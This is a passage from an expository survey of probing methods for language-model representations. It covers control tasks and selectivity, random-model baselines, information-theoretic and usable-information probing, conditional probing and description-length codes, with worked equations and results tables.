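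The results for finding grammatical dependencies were less clear. The simplest probe, a bilinear one that compares pairs of word vectors through a single matrix, was less accurate than the MLPs on the real task. But it also scored lower on the control, at 82.4%, against 93.0% for the MLP with one hidden layer and 92.0% for the MLP with two. Its selectivity was therefore 6.6, compared with −0.7 and 1.9 for the MLPs. Here dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity to 16.7, but it changed the MLPs' selectivity very little. When Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the bilinear probe (91.0%) was slightly more accurate than the MLP with one hidden layer (90.5%), but the MLP with two was still the most accurate, at 92.8%. They concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of what ELMo encodes about syntax, and that an MLP may sometimes be the right choice.

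ELMo could still encode syntax despite a negative selectivity, because the control may be easier than the real task. The probe has to memorize one of three rules for each word in the control, whereas in the real task it has to pick the right word out of the whole sentence. This possible difference in difficulty is a reason not to compare selectivity between tasks.

Selectivity is better for comparing probes on one task than for estimating how much a model knows, because the control score underestimates what a probe can get from word identity. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random labels, which gives a selectivity of 26. But in Zhang and Bowman's figures, which come from the same collection of annotated news text, a list of each word's most common tag was right 89.9% of the time. Memorising words could therefore account for about 90 of the probe's 97.2 points. Real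 tags are easier to memorise than random ones because words with similar vectors tend to share a tag.

### Which layer knows more about parts of speech?

Researchers often compare layers by training the same probe on each. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and also probed an untrained LSTM that ran on ELMo's word vectors.

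| Representation | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Accuracy was 0.6 points higher on layer 1, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on layer 2. The probe on layer 2 tagged only slightly better than the probe on the untrained network, yet it was over 10 points worse at memorising random labels. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that it had less access to word identities, so it must have used something else in the representation to tag as well as it did. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 would seem to contain almost nothing about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors already held.

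The argument is convincing for the comparison between layer 2 and the untrained network, but weaker for the one between layer 2 and layer 1. The reversal comes entirely from the control column, so it shows that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, not that parts of speech are easier. Layer 1 may contain the same grammatical information as layer 2, plus more information about word identity. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

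### When the two controls disagree

The layer comparison relies on control accuracy changing with the representation. But control accuracy is also supposed to measure the probe, since only the probe can learn the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested how compatible these two interpretations are. They tried a linear classifier, an MLP, and a soft prompt of 200 trained vectors as probes on both the small transformer GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights.

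| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The controls rank the probes differently. The soft prompt has the worst selectivity of the three on the trained model, because it memorised three quarters of the random labels. But it ranks best on the random-model baseline, because it scored 13.1% on random weights, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

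Li and colleagues trust the random-model baseline. They argue that control tasks assume a representation can't contain anything about random labels, so that the control score is due to the probe alone. If that were true, a probe would learn the labels equally well from any representation. But when the model's weights were random, the prompt's control score fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, and the other two probes lost 24 and 13 points, so the control score must depend on the representation too.

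Li and colleagues are right that control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone, but it doesn't follow that the soft prompt is a weak learner. GPT-2 can't have known a random list that the researchers had just made up, so the prompt must have learned those labels in training. The prompt works by steering the model's own layers, and layers with random weights give it nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, that noise in the random network hinders learning. A failure on random weights therefore reveals little about what the prompt can learn from a trained model, which is the case that matters. For soft prompts, the control task seems more informative than the random-weights test, and its result is a reason to be cautious about crediting the model with everything the prompt gets right.

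Random-model baselines also vary widely between studies. On very similar tagging tasks, an MLP probe reached 93.7% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and 47.9% on Li and colleagues' random GPT-2. The architectures differ, and so does the training. Li and colleagues trained their probes for a single pass over the data, while Zhang and Bowman used validation results to decide when to stop. Either difference might explain the gap. A low baseline is reassuring only if the probe was trained enough to learn the task.

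### A probe can learn a rule without memorising words

A control task measures only how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels. A probe can also learn the target task by finding the real rule, or a good shortcut, in its training examples. Random labels follow no rule, so a control task can't measure how well a probe finds one.

In the invented bracket experiment, a soft prompt could be right about 98.6% of the time by using a shortcut that ignores nesting. A control could assign each bracket string a random "yes" or "no". Because the test strings are new, memorizing the training labels doesn't help, and the prompt scores about 50%. Its selectivity is then about 48.6 points, close to the maximum, even though the prompt has learned only a shortcut and the model may know nothing about nesting.

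Hewitt and Liang themselves point out that general rules take fewer examples to learn than long lists. A vocabulary of 10,000 words requires 10,000 control labels, but the rule that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs covers hundreds of words. A probe can therefore be too small to memorise the list but easily large enough to learn the rule. This means Barez and colleagues claim too much when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe scored well by memorising, but the probe may still have learned the property on its own.

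Testing a probe on an untrained network can expose some rules that the probe has learned itself. If a probe can learn to count brackets from the activations of a network with random weights, its high score there will alert the researcher. But this test fails when the rule uses features that the model learned in training. In the earlier example, the probe combines two features, negation and whether the sentence would be true without it. An untrained network doesn't represent the second feature, so a small MLP probe scores badly on that network. The MLP may also be too small to memorise many random labels. It then passes both controls, even though it may be combining the two features itself on the trained model. Barez and colleagues describe such a property as computable from the representation without being encoded in it.

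Low selectivity also shows only that the probe could have memorised the task, and it may still have relied on the model's knowledge. Some researchers argue that a probe's ability to memorise should not count against it at all. This objection is part of the debate over how powerful probes should be.

### Control tasks on current models

Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report a control task. Many recent papers report results with random labels, but they assign the labels to different things, and some of these controls can't fail.

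The most common variant of the control task shuffles the labels between examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this with a probe that sorts the evidence available to a model into three states. On thirteen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels and averaged 0.332 on shuffled ones. The paper presents the difference as evidence that the probe isn't just separating arbitrary classes. But when each example gets its own random label, nothing learned in training applies to new examples, so a probe of any size will score about a third. The check can expose some faults in a test, such as a lopsided test set on which always guessing the same class does well, but it doesn't measure how powerful the probe is.

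*Cosine Misleads* (2026) has the same weakness in a milder form. It assigned a random answer letter to each question in a visual question-answering test, citing Hewitt and Liang for the method. If no question appears in both the training and test data, any probe will score about 25% on the control, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. Selectivity can still be used to compare positions in the model, and the paper found it was above 25 points at one position and below 10 at another.

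Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact and left out control tasks. They trained linear probes on a model's activations to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets. Their appendix argues that a control task would have no memorising to detect, because a probe that had memorised the training words would perform at chance on the test words.

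The argument is sound for Datta and colleagues' single-token probes, which were trained and tested on different tokens. A token reaches the model as a number that carries no spelling, so a probe can't work out the letters of an unseen token unless the model's vectors contain them. The argument is weaker for the whole-word probes, because different words can share pieces. A probe might learn during training that words ending in "ness" have at least two s's. Datta and colleagues reply that no combination of pieces occurs in both the training and test sets. But the number of s's in a word is the sum over its pieces, so remembering the pieces would help with new combinations. A control task for this design would need to assign random labels to word pieces instead of words.

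A control task must assign its random labels to something that recurs in the test data and that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a good example. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into a run where the model answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a state came from. One control gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen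 2.5 7B, so they had evidently learned more than position.

Shuffled labels can't reveal shortcuts in the wording, but a text-only classifier can. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used both, training the classifier on short strings of characters from the text, without the model's activations.

Selectivity is also harder to interpret when the score is not accuracy. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to track how 12 linguistic properties become readable as two Pythia models train. Some of these properties are numbers, such as how strongly two words are associated, so the control task assigns each pair of words a random number. The score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. It is negative when predictions are worse than that, which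 may well happen when a probe trained on random numbers is tested on new pairs. Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity larger than the probe's score on the real property, so reporting only the difference would overstate what the probe can read.

Control tasks catch false positives when used as a filter. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained MLP probes to read the colour of an object from the activations of six models. The right colour was among the probe's ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in every model, but the paper rejected these results because the control probes did as well or better on all six. When the task was to name something's category, the probes on two Gemma models scored at least 0.93 and their controls at most 0.20.

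The paper concludes that none of the decoders tested could recover the colour task from the activations. The tie between real and random labels is too weak to support this. There are few common colours, and ten guesses probably cover most of them, so almost any probe would score well on both sets of labels. A stricter score, such as whether the first guess is right, could still show a difference.

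## Should a probe be as simple or as powerful as possible?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and these are mostly simple ones. Some researchers argue instead for training the strongest probe possible. The two sides disagree partly because they want to measure different things.

### The case for simple probes

A linear probe has the same form as the last step of a language model. Alain and Bengio reasoned that a network must make information linearly separable for this last step, so a linear probe at an earlier layer measures how separable the information is by that point. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that linear probes are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and hard to confuse with a large network that solves the task itself. They also work surprisingly well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) lists several methods that read or steer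 activations with linear maps alone. One of them, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix to a middle layer, and the result already resembles a prediction of the next token.

The choice of probe hardly matters for some questions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language models and vision-language models for direction, angle and orientation. Nonlinear probes were more accurate overall than linear ones, but with both kinds Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

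In other cases, the choice of probe changes the conclusion. Researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs, to predict which moves were legal. When they probed its activations for the colour of the disc on each square, nonlinear probes succeeded but linear ones failed. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes worked. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) confirms this result with 99% accuracy.

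A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is to move. As in the earlier example of negation, an MLP can compute this combination but a weighted sum cannot. The nonlinear probes had probably extracted "mine", "theirs" and whose turn it was, and computed the colour themselves. Their success did not show that the model classified the discs differently from the researchers.

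The example also shows a weakness of linear probes, since anyone who had relied on them alone might have concluded that the model did not represent the board. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns against this inference and cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

### Probing as a measurement of information

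In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the best-known argument for powerful probes. They hold that a probing experiment should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a label, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label.

Let $T$ be the label, such as a part of speech, and $R$ the representation. The uncertainty about $T$ before seeing $R$ is its entropy, in bits:

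$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The 16 part-of-speech tags in the English data have an entropy of 3.61 bits, slightly less than the 4 bits they would have if all were equally common. Write $H(T \mid R)$ for the average uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody knows the true probability of each tag given a vector, so a researcher trains a probe $q$ to approximate it. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over the correct labels, and it splits into two parts:

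$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Apart from sampling error in the test set, a probe can only underestimate the information, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on the English tags. BERT's vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

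Pimentel and colleagues argue that, on this view, Hewitt and Liang posed a false choice when they asked whether a representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. They reason that a probe can learn to predict tags from the vectors only if the vectors contain information about tags. The argument is correct if the goal is to measure information, but it has a consequence that makes the measurement much less interesting.

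### Every representation holds the same information

Let $S$ be a sentence with a mark on the word to be tagged, and let $R$ be what a model computes from it. The chain rule of information theory allows two ways of dividing up what $S$ and $R$ together reveal about the label:

$$I(T;S) + I(T;R \mid S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S \mid R)$$

The model computes $R$ from $S$, so $R$ reveals nothing new to someone who has $S$, and $I(T;R \mid S)$ is zero. The last term can't be negative. It follows that

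$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;R)$$

This is the data-processing inequality introduced earlier, applied to sentences and labels. If we can also recover the sentence from $R$, then $I(T;S \mid R)$ is zero as well, and the two sides are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that one can. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a theorem that supports this assumption for decoder-only models, which predict the next token, but BERT is not a decoder-only model. Real activations also have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes in its summary of the theorem, so exact equality is an idealisation.

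Under that idealisation, a trained model, an untrained one and the bare sentence all contain the same amount of information about parts of speech, so researchers know the result before running the experiment. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They write that a perfect probe would yield insights about language but none about the representation, and they doubt that looking for syntax in representations makes sense under their own definition. They suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not attempt to define ease of extraction.

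### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. Where a control task replaces the labels, their control function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces the representation with something simpler, such as a vector that depends only on the word and ignores its context. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,\mathbf{c}) = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

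With perfect probes, this is how much information the rest of the sentence adds about a word's tag, beyond the word itself. That amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for every model.

To estimate the gain, the researchers trained 50 MLPs for each representation and kept the best. They compared multilingual BERT with two word-level controls in eleven languages. One control was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from text. The other was a one-hot code, which identifies the word but contains nothing about its similarity to other words. These are some of the part-of-speech results, in bits:

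| Language | Entropy of tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the tags' entropy. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, BERT was ahead in all eleven, by 1.2% (Turkish) to 12.2% (English). Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

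The percentages understate BERT's contribution, because knowing the word alone removes most of the uncertainty. On English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, less than half as much.

The negative gains are a bigger problem for the theory. A true gain can't be below zero, and Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes could not learn well enough from a finite training set. The two controls, fastText and one-hot codes, lead to the same conclusion. If no two words share a fastText vector, both controls identify the word exactly and must carry the same information about its tag. Yet in Tamil, with about 6,300 training words, fastText left 0.47 bits of uncertainty and one-hot codes left 1.57. The whole difference comes from how easily a probe can learn from each, so an experiment designed to measure total information was largely measuring ease of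 extraction.

### Is it wrong for a probe to memorise?

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. These tasks give each word a fixed label, as if "love" were always a noun or always a verb, when it can be either. They also argue that selectivity shouldn't penalise a probe for memorising words, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

The objection overlooks whether the model or the probe did the memorising. A speaker has learned from years of conversation that "table" is a noun, but a probe may have learned it from the researcher's labels. The source doesn't matter if we only want to know how much information is in the vectors. But if we want to know what the model learned in its own training, we have to separate that from what the probe memorised, so a penalty for memorising is not arbitrary.

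Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction with Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Combining the definitions above gives

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the representation holds a lot of information, which makes $I(T;R)$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL divergence small. Zhu and Rudzicz take these to be the two explanations Hewitt and Liang give for a probe's good performance.

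I think this defence is only half successful.

If every representation holds the same information, $I(T;R)$ is the same for all of them, and every difference in cross-entropy comes from the KL divergence. A small divergence shows that the probe fits well, but not whether the model had already made the information easy to extract or the probe needed large capacity and many labels.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with gain as ways of choosing a probe. They proved that the two differ only by constants when both are measured in cross-entropy and the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels don't meet the second condition, because the word determines the label and the representation reveals the word. The proof fits shuffled labels better, but those can't be used to detect memorising.

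The experiments don't show much agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 settings of MLP probes on multilingual BERT and ranked them by each criterion. They write that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They justify the phrase by pointing out that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated just as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. They also compared selectivity in accuracy with gain in cross-entropy, but their proof covers a different pair. A researcher who picked a probe by one criterion could easily have picked a different probe by the other criterion.

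### Three boxes

Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to get from a representation to an answer. Hewitt illustrates this in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* with three imaginary boxes. Each receives logic puzzles that ask which values of many true-or-false variables make a long formula true. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible settings, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every puzzle.

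If a puzzle has a solution, the gold box prints it in ones and zeros. The "unk" box prints it in an unknown code made of the words "blep" and "fren". A coin toss when the box was built decided which word means one. The "id" box prints a unique serial number for each puzzle.

All three boxes' outputs have the same mutual information with the answer. The serial number identifies the puzzle, and the puzzle determines its solutions, so with unlimited computation one could work out the answer from any box's output. In practice the serial number is no help, but the unk box is nearly as good as the gold one, because a single solved puzzle reveals the code for all the others. The probe here is the rule that translates "blep" and "fren" into ones and zeros, which takes very little learning.

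Hewitt concludes that a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict, and he thinks neural networks are often like the unk box. He accepts that a book also has knowledge in this sense. A better decoder may also reveal more later, he accepts, so any result is only a lower bound on what the system knows.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a measure. One first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

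$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting with no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

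In the negation example, suppose the two features are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together they determine whether the sentence is true, so the mutual information between the features and the sentence's truth is one bit. A linear probe can do no better than predict 50–50, so the usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for small MLPs. If the model's next layer combines the two features and stores the result along a single direction, the usable information for linear probes rises to one bit.

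Computation can therefore create usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional vectors. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error for usable information, and these are tighter for simpler families.

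*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the framework to compare representations, and points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

### Subtracting a baseline without penalising the model

Usable information also gives a better way to use baselines. The usual method trains one probe on the representation $R$ and another on a baseline $B$, such as static word vectors, and subtracts the scores, but this can badly understate what $R$ adds to $B$. Hewitt describes a sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe on static vectors gives both occurrences the same tag and gets 75% of the words right. A made-up representation encodes the part of speech only when it differs from the word's most common one. A probe on this representation scores 25%, which is 50 points below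 the baseline, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One receives $B$ and $R$ joined together, and the other receives $B$ and a vector of zeros. When the score is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

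In Hewitt's example, the joint probe gets every word right, so the result is +25 points instead of −50. The same idea helps explain the negative gains for BERT. Pimentel and colleagues trained separate probes on BERT and fastText. With perfect probes, subtracting one result from the other would give the same answer as conditioning, because BERT's vectors identify the word. A real probe may recover the word imperfectly from BERT's vectors, and this lowers BERT's measured gain.

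The problem also arises in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), which trained MLP probes on a multilingual encoder. The best probe classified Arabic questions with 85.7% accuracy, while a linear classifier using only weighted word counts reached 90.9%. Subtracting the classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives −5.2 points, but the encoder might still contain useful information that the word counts lack, which only a joint probe could detect.

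Hewitt and colleagues used their method to return to the question that selectivity had left open, which of ELMo's two layers is better for parts of speech. They trained linear probes with ELMo's input word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
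| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Layer 1 stays ahead on parts of speech, but its lead falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so Hewitt and Liang were right that word identity explained part of the difference. But layer 2's higher selectivity did not mean its grammatical information was easier to use. In the 12-layer transformer RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already present in the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much longer.

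### Choosing the family of probes

Usable information can settle some arguments once researchers agree on a family of probes. In the negation example, small MLPs can extract truth from the representation, but linear probes can't. The theory doesn't determine which of these facts matters. Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should choose the family for reasons outside the theory, and they treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. A simple family is a more specific hypothesis, so its success is more informative.

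In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed that a probe should have the same form as the model component that would have to use the information. This was a considerable change of position, since they had argued for the strongest possible probe two years earlier. For syntax, they chose the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from several words, and trained new heads to predict the grammatical tree of a sentence.

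They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. An attention-head probe could extract 28.0 of those bits (90%) from BERT and 82% from RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained network. A more restricted probe, similar to those in earlier work on syntax, recovered only 23 bits from the best layer, so a probe simpler than the model's own parts would have missed information that those parts could use. But none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. The experiment shows how much information about syntax such a head could extract, but not whether BERT extracts it.

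*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* looks for a geometric reason to choose one family of probes over another. Two networks can perform the same computation with different internal coordinates, so a family of probes should not depend on which coordinates a network uses. Linear probes meet this requirement for rotations and other linear changes of coordinates, because adjusting the probe's weights can always compensate. The paper examines which nonlinear families also meet it.

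Size alone is a poor reason to choose one probe over another. In the Othello experiments, the linear probe had 98,304 parameters. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* matched its accuracy with 56,582, using a probe that shares components between squares instead of learning each square separately.

### The number of labels

Usable information also ignores how many labels a researcher needs to find the best predictor in the family. A predictor that takes ten examples to learn counts the same as one that takes a million. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, bring the data back in. They model the probe as an agent that starts with a prior belief over its own parameters and updates it on a dataset $\mathbf{d}_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is how much the representation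 then improves the agent's predictions:

$$I_{\theta}(R \to T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) = H_{\theta}(T \mid \mathbf{d}_N) - H_{\theta}(T \mid R, \mathbf{d}_N)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies measured against the true labels. With no data, the value is zero, because Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors under which the representation makes no difference at first. With unlimited data, the value approaches the usable information for the agent's family, or the full mutual information if the family is rich enough. In between, it can be negative if the agent has overfitted a few examples and would have predicted better without the representation.

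They drew learning curves in four languages, from a single example to a whole annotated corpus. On English parts of speech, fixed random vectors for each word slowly approached fastText as the data grew, as expected if both identify the word and differ only in how hard they are to learn from. On dependency labels, BERT and its relatives had negative values when data was scarce, while fastText was already useful. With the full English corpus, ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, was ahead. The better representation can therefore depend on how many labels the probe receives, as well as on the probe's family and prior.

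## Can the amount a probe has to learn be measured in bits?

Pimentel and Cotterell's curves track a probe from its first labelled example to its last, but most papers report only the final accuracy, which doesn't show how much the probe had to learn from the labels. Codelength summarizes the whole curve as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe's probabilities. Researchers first used it to compare representations, and some now use it to ask whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or creates a new one.

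### Counting the cost of each label

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, she can use a code with shorter codewords for labels to which the probe gives high probability. The best such code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label with probability $p$. A label with probability 1 takes no bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

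Bob has no trained probe at the start, and sending him the weights of one would be expensive. So both begin with the same untrained probe. Alice sends the first label, both train the probe on it in exactly the same way, Alice sends the second label using the new probabilities, and so on. Let $x_i$ be the activations for example $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, and $p_{i-1}$ the probe after training on the first $i-1$ examples. The codelength is

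$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In practice, the researcher just adds up the losses without sending anything. The probe has to predict each label before training on it, so memorising a label doesn't reduce the number of bits counted for it.

The table compares two made-up probes that learn from four yes/no labels. It gives the probability each probe assigns to the correct label and the number of bits needed to encode that label.

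| Label | Fast learner | Cost | Slow learner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Total | | about 1.5 | | about 3.1 |

Both probes get the last two labels right, so they end with the same accuracy. But the slow learner needs twice as many bits, not far below the four needed to send the labels without a probe. Overconfidence also increases codelength. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, sending that label takes 6.6 bits, so a badly calibrated probe can have a long code even if it is usually right.

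### Description-length probing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed reporting codelength instead of accuracy. Retraining a probe after every label would take too long, so their online code works in blocks. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. The sender and receiver each train a probe on that block and use it to encode and decode the next 0.1%, then train a new one on all the labels sent so far. The blocks roughly double in size until a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half.

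They also tried a variational code, which does send the probe's weights. It describes each weight by a range of plausible values, so a weight that needs little precision takes few bits. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels, and it removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. The two codes gave similar results.

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, with about 950,000 training words. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. These are the results for ELMo with the online code, in thousands of bits. Layer 0 holds the word vectors, which don't depend on context.

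| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the probe was less than six percentage points more accurate on real tags than on random labels, but the random labels took over five times as many bits to encode. The real tags took about a tenth of a bit per word.

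On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on real tags, which, unlike the random labels, can depend on context. Yet the random labels took far more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. The variational code also produced a larger probe for the random labels. On layer 1, it kept 272 and 260 units in the two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for real tags.

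Codelength was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on layer 0. Accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but layer 1 always had the shorter code. Conditional probing later also ranked layer 1 above layer 2. Part of layer 1's lead may still come from word identity, since the control labels also took fewer bits to transmit from layer 1.

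For an untrained baseline, they kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced everything above them with random matrices. The table compares layer 1 of ELMo with layer 1 of this baseline on four tasks, again with codelengths in thousands of bits. Constituents are phrases such as noun phrases, semantic roles mark who did what to whom, and coreference means that two expressions refer to the same thing.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Codelength, word vectors | Codelength, random | Codelength, trained |
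|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 86.4% | 77.6% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% | 84.4% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 60 | 65 | 51 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the random layers were only two points less accurate than the trained ones, but their code was about 50% longer. The random layers saved 168,000 bits compared with the word vectors, more than 60% of what the trained layers saved, which means that much of the benefit came from mixing in neighbouring words. On constituents, the random layers saved only 12% as much as the trained ones. The coreference results were less clear, because with the variational code the trained network's second layer needed slightly more bits than the random network's, 56,800 against 54,300.

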